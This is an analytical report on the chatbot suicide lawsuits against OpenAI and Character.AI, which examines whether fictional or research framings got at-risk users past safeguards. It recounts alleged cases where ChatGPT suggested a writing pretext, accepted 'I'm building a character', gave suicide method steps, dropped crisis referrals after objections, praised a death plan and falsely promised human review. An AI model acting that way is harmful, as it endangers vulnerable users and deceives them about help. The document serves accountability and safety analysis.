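# Fictional and research framings by at-risk users in the 2025 chatbot harm lawsuits

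## What are these lawsuits, and what is a framing-based exception?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer most requests and decline some, and the reason a user gives for asking can determine whether they answer. In 2024 and 2025, families sued two chatbot companies, OpenAI and Character.AI, in American courts over deaths by suicide and other psychological harm. Some of their court filings describe a person in crisis who received harmful content after the conversation had taken the form of a story, research or some other harmless task. The cases raise the question of how far a stated purpose should change what a chatbot tells a person who may be in danger. Chatbot developers had to answer that question before any judge considered it.

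In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

### The suits and where they stand

The earliest suit concerned Character.AI, a product made for fiction, which lets people talk with chatbots that play real or invented characters. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his own life. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did not reach trial. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

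Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, settled related suits from Colorado, New York and Texas at the same time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked to AI chatbots* that the terms are secret and the filings contain no admission of liability. *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits* (Kang, 2026) lists two teenagers' deaths by suicide among the settled claims. The second death seems to be that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado whose case eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* covers alongside Setzer's.

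ChatGPT is a general assistant, which people use for homework and recipes as much as for stories. On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. On 6 November two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California. These concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic (too ready to agree with and flatter the user), as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought out in May 2024, is the model at issue in all eight suits:

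| Suit | Person concerned | Plaintiff | Court | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Adam Raine, 16 | His parents | San Francisco | Death by suicide |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | His father | San Francisco | Death by suicide |
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23 | His parents | Los Angeles | Death by suicide |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26 | His mother | San Francisco | Death by suicide |
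| Fox | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | His wife | Los Angeles | Death by suicide |
| Madden | Hannah Madden, 32 | Herself | Los Angeles | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Himself | San Francisco | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks, 48 | Himself | Los Angeles | Delusions |

The lawsuits make similar legal claims. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads both strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and for OpenAI's failure to warn of the danger. Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Four of the November suits also invoke California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide.

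All eight suits are now in one proceeding, along with four newer ones. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, granted the plaintiffs' petition to coordinate them. OpenAI supported the petition, but Matthew Raine, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. Coordination puts one judge in charge of the work before trial, so that the same OpenAI employee does not have to testify separately in each case, but the suits remain separate and can be tried separately. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected to question at least 20 company personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for the first eight cases alone.

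The proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431), held about two dozen suits by July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs (*San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, MLex, 2026). On 1 December there were 33 suits (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). None of the coordinated suits had gone to trial by then. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law, while the families argue that it is a product. This threshold question is still open.

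State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and some also say that users can easily get around its guardrails (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model is first trained on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue a passage on almost any subject, including dangerous ones. In a second stage, people, or other models following written instructions, compare possible replies, and the developer trains the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Most refusals come from this second stage. They are tendencies whose strength depends on all the words in the conversation that the model is working from, and they don't require a list of forbidden subjects.

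Written rules guide the training. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Developers can also add instructions, hidden from the user, before a conversation. A rule may explicitly address the purpose of a request, for instance by allowing dark themes in fiction, or it may require the model to assume good intentions and leave the rest to training.

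Chatbot companies often use a moderation classifier, a program separate from the model that scores messages for harmful content such as self-harm. The company decides whether a high score blocks the reply, brings up a crisis line, alerts a human reviewer or is only logged. The difference between detecting harmful content and acting on it matters in *Raine*. The parents allege that OpenAI could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, wrote in its *Litigation Case Study* that self-harm flags on Adam's account rose tenfold while the chatbot kept talking with him.

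A stated purpose affects these safeguards in different ways. Phrases like "for my novel" mostly accompanied innocent requests in the model's training examples, so they can make the model less likely to refuse even where no rule mentions novels. A classifier that scores each message alone may rate a question about an invented character as mild, even if the same user wrote an hour earlier about wanting to die.

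Developers could avoid all this by ignoring users' purposes, but a chatbot that treated every question about suicide as an emergency would be useless to novelists who write about it, students who read Durkheim on it, and clinicians who have to judge how dangerous a patient's plan is. It might also drive away people in distress who find it easier to raise the subject indirectly. But the number of people at risk is large. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide on it in a given week, a figure that JURIST repeats. That is only 0.15 percent of users, but they are presumably a much larger share of the people who ask about suicide, and any rule for stories about suicide will apply to them too.

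A chatbot can give a novelist or student much of what they need without method information, meaning practical detail about how to carry out self-harm. It can discuss grief, motive, history or the aftermath for a family, for example. The lawsuits are most serious where a purpose that would justify discussing self-harm seems to have led the chatbot to give method information as well.

### Framing-based exceptions

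A framing-based exception is a rule or learned habit that leads a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, because the user has given a reason such as writing a story or doing research.

The word "otherwise" makes this definition hard to apply. If a chatbot gives method information to someone who says it is for a screenplay, but would have given the same reply to the bare question, the screenplay made no difference and the failure lies in the basic safeguard. Telling these cases apart requires the replies to both versions of the request, and a real conversation usually contains only one. The strongest evidence comes from transcripts in which the user asks, is refused, gives a purpose and then gets an answer. Even these fall short of proof, because chatbot replies are partly random and a chatbot can refuse a question once and answer it on the second try.

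It also matters who introduced the frame. Often the user did, and OpenAI's defence in *Raine* includes the point that Adam said he was building a character. But a chatbot can also suggest a frame by declining a request and adding that it could help if this were for a piece of writing. The user then learns which words will work, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT did this with their son. It would be odd to say that a user who accepts such a suggestion has outwitted the system, whatever one thinks of a user who arrives with a cover story.

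On Character.AI, users do not have to claim to be writing a story, because every conversation with a television character is already fiction. There is no version of the request without the fictional framing to compare it with, and the difficulty is instead recognising when a user is sincere. When a user writes to a character about dying, the message may be a line of dialogue or a disclosure about themselves, and the fictional setting makes it more likely to be read as dialogue.

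A user's stated purpose may be sincere, or it may be a pretext that hides the real one. With an at-risk user (a person whose messages or circumstances suggest a danger of self-harm, whether or not the system recognises it), there is good reason to expect a mixture. A depressed seventeen-year-old may really be writing a story about a narrator who wants to die, and may also want to die themselves. Purposes also shift over weeks of conversation, and a user who first wanted help with a school essay may later have a different reason for asking without saying so.

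The chatbot receives the same words in each case and can tell the cases apart, if at all, only by what else the person has written. Sincerity doesn't make an answer safe, since method information can harm an at-risk writer whose novel is real. Someone who uses a pretext, meanwhile, may just be embarrassed to ask directly. Knowing whether a person lied about a story therefore leaves most questions about the danger they were in unanswered.

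### What court papers can and cannot establish

Nearly everything public about these conversations comes from people with a stake in the outcome. A complaint sets out a plaintiff's allegations and legal claims, and the plaintiff's lawyers pick the passages that help their client. OpenAI did the same in its answer, the defendant's formal reply. The company filed the Raine transcripts under seal, so outsiders can read only the excerpts that each side chose. The Center for Humane Technology's statement that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did may well be right, but nobody outside the case can check the count or see how many of ChatGPT's mentions were appeals to seek help.

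Allegations in the suits tend to become statements of fact when repeated. eWEEK reported as fact that Character.AI had failed to put proper safety measures in place, although the case settled before any court decided the point. The Tech Justice Law Project writes on its website that people died "at the inducement of" ChatGPT, which its lawyers have yet to prove. Some accounts also contain small errors. The lawyers' memorandum in support of coordination gives Joshua Enneking's age as both 32 and 26, and at one point dates the Raine suit to 2026.

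Trials would test some of this under oath, and the exchange of evidence before trial could reveal how OpenAI trained GPT-4o to treat fiction. The Character.AI settlements make a trial unlikely in the suits they cover. Five deaths cannot show how often a stated purpose gets past a safeguard, because conversations in which a chatbot recognized a pretext or harmlessly helped a novelist do not lead to lawsuits.

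## What happened when Adam Raine said he was building a character?

On about 21 March 2025, three weeks before he died, Adam Raine told ChatGPT that he was building a character. ChatGPT had resisted his question until he gave this purpose. The exchange takes up only a few paragraphs of his parents' *First Amended Complaint*, but it is the complaint's clearest sign that ChatGPT made an exception for a fictional framing. According to the rest of the complaint, ChatGPT also gave Adam information about suicide methods before and after this exchange, when he had mentioned no story. That makes it hard to accept the exchange as the explanation for the whole case, as some press accounts treated it.

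### The months before

Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Around that time a chronic illness led him to switch to online schooling, and he began staying up late, according to Oman Observer's *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, a reprint of a New York Times article. In late November he told the chatbot that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life. It replied with sympathy and encouraged him to think about what did feel meaningful.

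In December, Raine wrote that he found it calming to know he could die by suicide if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT acknowledged how hard this was to share and told him that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

By January Adam was asking ChatGPT about methods. The family's lawyers say that it repeatedly answered in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources, and that he then asked for more. They quote almost nothing from these conversations, so a reader cannot tell what reasons, if any, he gave for asking.

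According to the complaint, Adam asked ChatGPT on March 10 whether it would consider him suicidal, and it replied that what he described was suicidal ideation. He then wrote that he had made preparations in his room many times without going through with it, which ChatGPT called "active" suicidal ideation. In other messages, which the lawyers quote without dates, he said that he would end his life that night and, some hours later, that he still wanted to. Each time, ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation.

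So when Adam mentioned a character, ChatGPT had itself described him as actively suicidal eleven days earlier.

### The exchange of 21 March

The exchange began when Adam asked a general question about one method without giving a reason. ChatGPT already provided method information in its first answer, which gave a list, commented on how effective the items were, and added a second list he had not asked for.

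ChatGPT then offered to help with tone, character psychology or realism if Adam let it know he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". It said it was also there for him if he was asking for personal reasons.

Adam next asked whether one particular arrangement would be enough. The complaint does not quote ChatGPT's reply. Instead, the lawyers summarize it in square brackets, writing that the chatbot at first resisted and provided crisis resources. Adam answered, "No, I'm building a character right now." ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and told him that, for a character, the answer was yes. It then listed what was needed and described the steps in order.

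At 4:17 the next morning, Adam wrote to ChatGPT again, after what the complaint describes as his first suicide attempt. The lawyers say he had followed the chatbot's instructions precisely, but the message they quote is less clear. In it, Adam asks whether what he did counted as the method he and ChatGPT had discussed, and he refers to ChatGPT having told him that it would not have worked. The excerpts contain no such remark, so at least one relevant message is missing from the public account.

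ChatGPT made its offer after it had given Adam general information without needing a story, and before it had refused anything. Mentioning a character seems to have got him a more specific answer. The wording of the reply supports this, since ChatGPT explicitly tied its "yes" to the character. He might have got the same answer by asking again, but of all the replies in the complaint, this is the one where the stated purpose most probably made a difference.

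ChatGPT's answer would have been bad even if Adam had really been building a character. It had offered help with tone, psychology and realism, but it supplied a procedure. None of the conversations quoted in the complaint shows him working on a story, although he did discuss novels with ChatGPT, including one about suicide.

### What OpenAI's systems had on record

ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details from a user's conversations for use in later ones, was on by default, and Adam left it on. According to the complaint, it had recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". OpenAI had additional safeguards for minors that were supposed to block instructions for suicide, as Oman Observer notes, but it is unclear whether they were active on his account.

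The lawyers write that ChatGPT had the full history of Adam's suicidal thoughts when it answered him on 21 March. This may overstate what information the model had. ChatGPT stores conversations separately, and a saved note of someone's age contains much less information than the text of what he wrote on 10 March. By the last night, however, the model clearly had some of the history, because it mentioned the August date Adam had earlier chosen for his death.

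The complaint also gives figures from OpenAI's moderation classifier:

| Classifier record alleged in the complaint | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Of these, scored above 50% | 181 |
| Of these, scored above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2–3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Score of the last photograph Adam sent | 0% |

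More than half of the flagged messages scored 50 percent or less, so many of these flags were weak. One weak flag means little, since plenty of people write something dark once, but several hundred flags on one account, arriving more and more often, are much harder to explain innocently. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for such patterns.

Adam's last photograph showed his preparations, and the classifier scored it zero. The lawyers contrast that score with OpenAI's statement that the classifier can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. The score was zero plausibly because the picture showed an object and no person or injury, and because the classifier scored it without the surrounding conversation. But the chatbot identified the object correctly, and then discussed how well it would work.

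The complaint presents these figures as scores that OpenAI's systems recorded while Adam was typing, but for the photograph it cites the Moderation API, a version of the classifier that OpenAI also offers to outside developers. The lawyers may have run some or all of Adam's messages through that tool after his death. If so, the figures would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it did detect. The complaint gives no score for the message about building a character, which would be the most useful one for judging how a stated purpose affects a classifier.

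### Exchanges with and without a story

The complaint quotes or summarises nine main episodes in which, according to the family, ChatGPT's replies were harmful. Adam gave fiction as his purpose in one of them.

| Date (2025) | What Adam wrote or sent | What ChatGPT did | Fictional purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January | Questions about several methods | Gave method information, sometimes with crisis resources | Unclear (summary only) |
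| 21 March | A general question about one method | Gave method information, some of it unasked | No |
| 21 March | A more specific question | Resisted, then gave method information | Yes |
| 22 March | An account of his first attempt | Consoled him and gave more method information | No |
| 24 March | An account of a second attempt, with a photograph of the injury | Sympathised and told him how to hide it | No |
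| 27 March | A wish to leave a sign so that someone would stop him | Urged him not to | No |
| 6–7 April | A detailed plan for his death | Praised the plan in literary terms | No |
| 10 April | Worry that his parents would blame themselves | Offered to help him write them a letter | No |
| 11 April | A photograph of his preparations, with questions | Assessed them and offered improvements | No |

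Some of these replies have little to do with framing-based exceptions. When ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving a sign for his family, for example, it did not give him information that it would otherwise have withheld. The replies of 6 and 7 April are unusual because Adam had not presented the plan for his own death as fiction, yet ChatGPT responded as if it were a piece of writing and compared it to the ending of a story.

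In the remaining episodes, which involve method information, Adam might have mentioned a story in a passage that the lawyers cut, since they shortened many of the conversations. ChatGPT's replies make this unlikely for three of them. On 21 March it invited him to say if he was asking as a writer, which would have been pointless if he had already said so. On 22 March it addressed him as someone who had just survived a real attempt.

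The clearest example is from the last night. At 4:33 a.m. on 11 April, Adam sent the photograph, wrote that he was practising, and asked whether the arrangement would work on a person. ChatGPT gave a technical assessment and added that if he had a non-technical reason for asking, they could talk about it without judgment. Until then, it was arguably treating the question as idle curiosity. Adam then told it what the arrangement was for. ChatGPT thanked him for "being real about it", said it knew what he was asking, and confirmed that the arrangement could work. His mother found his body a few hours later.

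Partway through the conversation, Adam's questions could no longer be read as research for a character, but ChatGPT kept giving him information about methods. The Raines' lawyers blame a line in OpenAI's Model Spec that told the model to "assume best intentions", but that doesn't explain well why it continued in a reply that acknowledged his real intention. Other explanations seem at least as likely. Adam had named a date in August, so the model may have treated the danger as real but distant. OpenAI has also conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, though the lawyers reply that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

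Something similar had happened on the morning of 22 March, when Adam sent a message showing that the previous day's character had very probably been a pretext. If ChatGPT's answers had depended on the story, they should have stopped at that point. Instead, ChatGPT gave him more detail about the same method.

Press reports often missed this distinction. DW wrote that ChatGPT described suicide methods as long as Adam claimed he wasn't asking about himself, but the exchanges of 22 March and 11 April contradict this. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that he got past the safeguards by saying he was writing a story, but the harmful exchange it quoted as an example came from the last night, when he made no such claim.

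If OpenAI had removed every exception for fiction on 20 March 2025, ChatGPT might well have refused the specific question the next day. But there is no reason to think it would have refused the general question before it, or those of 22 March and 11 April, because the basic safeguard was failing even without a fictional framing.

A reasonable objection is that the fictional purpose could have influenced later answers in which Adam no longer mentioned it. A model works partly from its own earlier replies, so once it has given instructions it may be more likely to elaborate on them. This might explain the reply of 22 March, if it came in the same conversation as the one about the character, but it can't explain the answer ChatGPT gave before the character came up.

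Adam used a pretext in one of the nine episodes, but that ratio also can't show how often he did so overall. His parents' lawyers chose the episodes, and they had little reason to quote conversations in which he invented a cover story unprompted.

### Who thought of the story?

The two sides agree that Adam falsely told ChatGPT he was building a character and that it then gave him information, but they disagree about where he got the idea of saying this.

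According to the complaint, ChatGPT taught Adam "how to circumvent its safety protocols by claiming creative purposes". The order of events supports this. ChatGPT made its offer, which included the word "character", and Adam asked his more specific question immediately afterwards. When he met resistance, he used a purpose that ChatGPT had just described. The New York Times reporter also wrote that ChatGPT gave Adam the idea of a story.

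The lawyers overstate their case when they add that ChatGPT was acknowledging that Adam was probably asking for personal reasons. ChatGPT mentioned both possibilities without saying which was more likely. Its response was still bad, because it raised the possibility that the question was personal, had strong evidence that it was, and accepted a seven-word denial.

In the answer it filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI says Adam repeatedly got round the safeguards by claiming his requests were for fiction or academic work, which the company also treats as a breach of its terms of use. If he did this often, the exchange of 21 March was part of a habit, and ChatGPT's offer may have played a small role in it. The offer in the complaint mentions only writing, so Adam must have thought of the academic purposes himself or taken them from another offer that the lawyers do not quote.

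Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). Both accounts could be partly right. Adam might have picked up the idea from ChatGPT in March and then used it many times, or he might have used it since January and taken ChatGPT's offer as confirmation that it worked. OpenAI's version also counts against the company, because the more often a transparent excuse worked for a boy who had said he was suicidal, the weaker the safeguard must have been.

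OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats shows it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A Washington Post analysis of account data from the family's lawyers counted 74 warnings against suicide from ChatGPT, along with 243 mentions by ChatGPT of the method Adam eventually used, Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports. The two totals of warnings need not conflict, since one might include suggestions to talk to a friend and the other might not.

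Neither total is much evidence of how well the safeguards worked, because neither shows whether the warning replaced the method information or only came before it. On 21 March ChatGPT gave Adam crisis resources and then, one message later, the instructions, an exchange that would be recorded as a success in a count of referrals.

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told employees in an internal message that some responses in Adam's last days showed areas where the safeguards "did not work as intended". She did not say which responses she meant.

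### What only the full transcripts could settle

OpenAI's excerpts from the chats are sealed, and the family declined to show The New York Times the full transcript. Several disputed points depend on the unpublished text:

- **The missing refusal.** If ChatGPT's bracketed reply on 21 March repeated the offer to help with writing, the claim that it taught Adam the pretext becomes much stronger. If it asked him directly whether he was in danger and he said no, OpenAI's account looks better. His "No", and ChatGPT's thanks for "clarifying", suggest that it had asked or assumed something about his reasons.
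- **The first pretext.** A fictional or academic purpose from January or February would show that Adam did not learn the technique from the offer in March.
- **The refusals that held.** The complaint quotes questions that ChatGPT answered. Nobody outside the case knows how many it refused, or whether it refused questions without a stated purpose more often than questions with one.
- **The boundaries between chats.** These would show whether the replies of 21 and 22 March belonged to one conversation, and how much of Adam's history the model had in front of it.

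The complaint's main account of the last night ends with ChatGPT seeming to endorse Adam's reasons for wanting to die. Some sixty paragraphs later, the lawyers quote more of the same reply, in which ChatGPT asked him to talk before he did anything final. Leaving out that request changes the impression the reply gives, although the request doesn't excuse the earlier technical assessment. The complaint also gives two dates for the conversation about Adam's parents, one five days before his death and the other 10 April, the day before he died.

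Someone would have to rerun GPT-4o on the same conversation, with the character left out, to find out how ChatGPT would have answered Adam on 21 March without it. Even complete transcripts would not show this.

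## Which other lawsuits involve a story, a role-play or a harmless pretext?

Several other suits against OpenAI allege that a person told ChatGPT plainly that they wanted to die and that it went on talking with them, which is nearly the opposite of Adam Raine's exchange about a character. In the Character.AI suits, the product itself supplied the fiction. One case against OpenAI, *Lacey*, may resemble *Raine*, depending on how a 17-year-old worded his question.

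When the plaintiffs' lawyers petitioned to coordinate the first eight suits against OpenAI, they had to show what the suits had in common. Their memorandum in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists common features such as a memory that collects intimate details, a human-like manner, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. The lawyers also say that ChatGPT often fails to notice acute distress. They do not mention fiction, role-play or research, or any way of talking the chatbot out of a refusal.

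That omission is weaker evidence than it looks. Lawyers who want one judge to hear many cases stress what the cases have in common, and whether a user gave a false purpose varies from person to person. Mentioning false purposes would also help OpenAI, which accuses Adam Raine of giving one.

The memorandum is unreliable on individual cases. The lawyers name "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms behind all five deaths, including Adam's, although the chats that his parents' lawyers quote show despair but no obvious delusion. They also list a wrongful death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive.

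### People who said what they meant

Joshua Enneking discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length over several months, according to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by his mother's lawyers. They write that the chatbot affirmed his feeling that he had no other way out and gave him information about methods, including how to obtain what he needed. It had also told him that the chat would go to the police if he described an imminent plan in detail. On the day he died, in August 2025, he spent hours describing one, which the lawyers call a cry for help. They say that nobody came and that OpenAI had no system of human review to carry out what the chatbot had promised.

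If this is right, Enneking made his intention as explicit as he could because he believed that someone would act on it, which is the opposite of using a pretext. A rule requiring ChatGPT to distrust doubtful purposes would not have helped him that day, because he gave no such purpose.

The summary does not show what Enneking said when he asked his practical questions. His lawyers mention no reason for them, and he may have given none. His months of disclosure do not settle this, because Adam Raine was open about wanting to die in some conversations and gave a false purpose in another.

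The suit over Zane Shamblin's death includes a similar allegation about human help. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's review of the complaint, describes Shamblin as a successful student who started using ChatGPT for homework and came to depend on it over months of conversation. His parents allege that in a four-hour chat just before he died, ChatGPT romanticised suicide, praised his preparations and repeatedly asked whether he was ready. They also allege that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human, then continued the conversation itself. In both suits, the lawyers accuse ChatGPT of making a false statement about human help to a user who was honest about himself.

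A pretext seems unlikely to explain those four hours. A chatbot that asks a person whether he is ready is treating his intention as real, or at least has been given no story in which the question would make sense. According to McGuireWoods, the parents described the tone as "romanticised", and it resembles ChatGPT's literary praise for Adam Raine's plan in April 2025. In both cases ChatGPT may have started writing as if in a story without anyone asking it to, which a rule about users' stated purposes would not catch.

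The remedy that Shamblin's parents propose also has little to do with the user's purpose. They argue that a safer design was feasible, such as a chatbot that truly refuses or ends a conversation about self-harm, or one that escalates a crisis properly. Ending the conversation whenever self-harm comes up would have stopped the four-hour chat, but it would presumably also stop a novelist from working on a scene that involves self-harm.

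McGuireWoods' account is secondhand and contains at least one mistake. The firm says the parents sued without a lawyer, but the coordination memorandum lists three sets of lawyers for them. The memorandum also shows that theirs is the only one of the first eight suits to invoke California's manslaughter law.

The lawyers' memorandum has little more than a sentence on Joseph Ceccanti, whose wife brought the *Fox* suit. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT caused him delusions and suicidal thoughts before his death, but they don't indicate whether he gave a purpose for his requests. Delusions would also complicate the idea of a pretext, because a person who asks for help with a mission that exists only in his mind believes the false purpose he gives.

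### The unanswered question in *Lacey*

A user can also make a question sound harmless without a story, by mentioning an ordinary use for the information. This is probably harder for a chatbot to detect than Adam's claim about a character, because the user doesn't have to mention death.

The complaint over Amaurie Lacey's death does not say what reason, if any, he gave for asking ChatGPT about suicide methods, so it does not establish whether he used a pretext. *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, which Tech Justice Law filed for his father, alleges that he became intensely attached to ChatGPT and withdrew from other people and activities. After some weeks, according to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him explicit information about a method, which he followed. He died on 2 June 2025.

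The lack of any mention of a pretext is weak evidence that there was none. The summary is only a few paragraphs long and seems to share text with other clients' summaries. Its update on the coordinated proceeding refers to "Hannah's case", as does the update for Enneking.

If Amaurie asked bluntly, the basic safeguard failed, as it did when ChatGPT answered Adam's first general question on 21 March. If he named an everyday use and ChatGPT accepted it, *Lacey* would be the second case where a stated purpose plausibly made a difference, and the first where the purpose was unrelated to writing. But an everyday purpose could explain only part of what the lawyers describe, because some of the information ChatGPT allegedly gave him concerned the lethal effect itself, which has no everyday use.

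What he had told ChatGPT in the preceding weeks would also matter. The lawyers describe dependence and withdrawal, but they do not say in the summary that he had spoken about suicide before he asked. If he had not, ChatGPT had much less evidence of risk than it did with Adam or Enneking, and an innocent explanation would have been easier to believe.

### An objection that worked like a pretext

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* in her mother's 2026 suit covers about twenty months of Carrier's ChatGPT use. In recounting her chats, the lawyers describe a long series of plain statements and mention no story, research project or hypothetical.

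In March 2024 she asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts. It suggested a helpline, therapy, a safety plan and talking to someone she trusted. When she then wrote that she wanted to die, it urged her to seek help right away. Her mother's lawyers accept that it continued to reply appropriately through 2024. GPT-4o, the model at issue in these suits, became her default in May of that year, so it seems to have handled open disclosure of suicidal thoughts reasonably well for some months.

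The lawyers blame OpenAI's later updates for the change. They may be right, and OpenAI withdrew one update in April 2025 because it made the model too agreeable. But Alice's conversations also became longer and more intimate over the same period, and ChatGPT stored more and more about her. Her chat history alone is not enough to separate these causes.

On 17 April 2025 she asked GPT-4o which methods were most effective. She phrased this as a factual question, as a public health student might, but the lawyers don't report that she gave any such reason for asking. On 1 June she wrote that she was thinking about different ways to kill herself. That summer she also asked factual questions relevant to one method. GPT-4o answered at length and offered to go on to related topics, including how to support a person who was recovering. This suggests that it treated her as someone who might be worried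 about a friend, though she had apparently said nothing of the kind.

ChatGPT names conversations automatically, and the titles of her chats are some evidence of how it interpreted them. It titled the April chat as a how-to question. Its title for an exchange on the evening of 1 July, when she said she wanted to attempt suicide again, sounded like encouragement. Neither title suggests that ChatGPT had mistaken the conversation for fiction.

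GPT-4o suggested that Alice call a crisis line, and she answered that all they do is call the police or hang up. It then dropped the suggestion, agreed that calling could feel dangerous to people like her, and told her it would not push the idea that night.

Alice was objecting to a kind of help, very likely sincerely, rather than asking for information. Still, her objection had much the same effect as Adam's claim about a character. In both cases, ChatGPT applied a safeguard, the user gave a reason against it, and ChatGPT dropped it in the next reply. If both complaints describe these exchanges fairly, GPT-4o too readily accepted whatever reason a user gave, whether or not it involved fiction.

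GPT-4o did show some resistance. It once wrote to Alice that it would not help her die, although the lawyers call this a lie, given everything else it wrote to her. It also gave her a crisis number on 1 July and told her to reach out to someone, but the lawyers say that it kept ending its replies with an invitation to stay and talk.

According to the complaint, the chatbot never suggested that Alice seek help from a person in her last conversation, which began at 3:58 the next afternoon. It speculated that her partner was seeing someone else. A friend had set out to visit her that day, but Alice told the friend not to come.

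### Role-play as the normal mode

Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and began talking regularly with several characters from *Game of Thrones*, according to WORLD's *Tragic case asks whether First Amendment covers AI*. The app could voice the characters, which made the conversations more realistic. By early 2024 he had fallen in love with one character, Daenerys Targaryen, and repeatedly told her so.

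His mother, Megan Garcia, noticed only that he had left the junior varsity basketball team, his grades had dropped, and he was shutting himself in his room. The family found him a tutor and a therapist. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that Garcia learned about the character after his death in February 2024.

In the exchange the press quotes most often, Setzer told the character how much he wanted to "come home" to her, and the character urged him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards. Both messages are ordinary romantic dialogue within the story, but when a boy is thinking about suicide, "come home" can also mean that he intends to kill himself.

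Some retellings remove this ambiguity. AWKO Law, a firm that advertises for clients, presents the character's words in its *Parent's Guide* as a response to an expression of suicidal intent. Setzer's message does not express that on its face, and reading it that way depends on what he had written before. Boyle, in *This Mom Wants to Hold AI Companies Accountable After Her Son's Suicide*, quotes Garcia's testimony to Congress that her son had confided suicidal thoughts and that the chatbot never told him it was an AI or that he should talk to a human. If so, the system had enough information to treat "come home" as a possible sign of suicidal intent, provided that it treated the earlier messages as his own and not as lines in a scene.

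Unlike Adam Raine, Setzer did not reframe a request, and the accounts of his last exchange do not show him asking for method information. The alleged harm is that the chatbot encouraged him. A general assistant would be expected to respond to a plain statement about wanting to die by stepping back and mentioning a crisis line. A role-play chatbot is supposed to answer as its character would, and a character in love would respond affectionately, so any safeguard has to interrupt the role-play that the user came for.

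Character.AI showed users an on-screen notice that its characters' words were made up. The notice is meant for users who have started to believe the character is real. It does not prevent the opposite error, in which the system mistakes a user's real statement for fiction, and that error is probably more dangerous. Garcia's testimony suggests that the notice may not have worked well even for its intended purpose, because it was only a line of small print and the character behaved throughout as if she were real.

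The company does face a hard problem, because characters in *Game of Thrones* talk about death constantly, and a chatbot that broke character at every mention would be useless for that kind of fiction. But breaking character once to ask whether the user is all right would disrupt the story very little.

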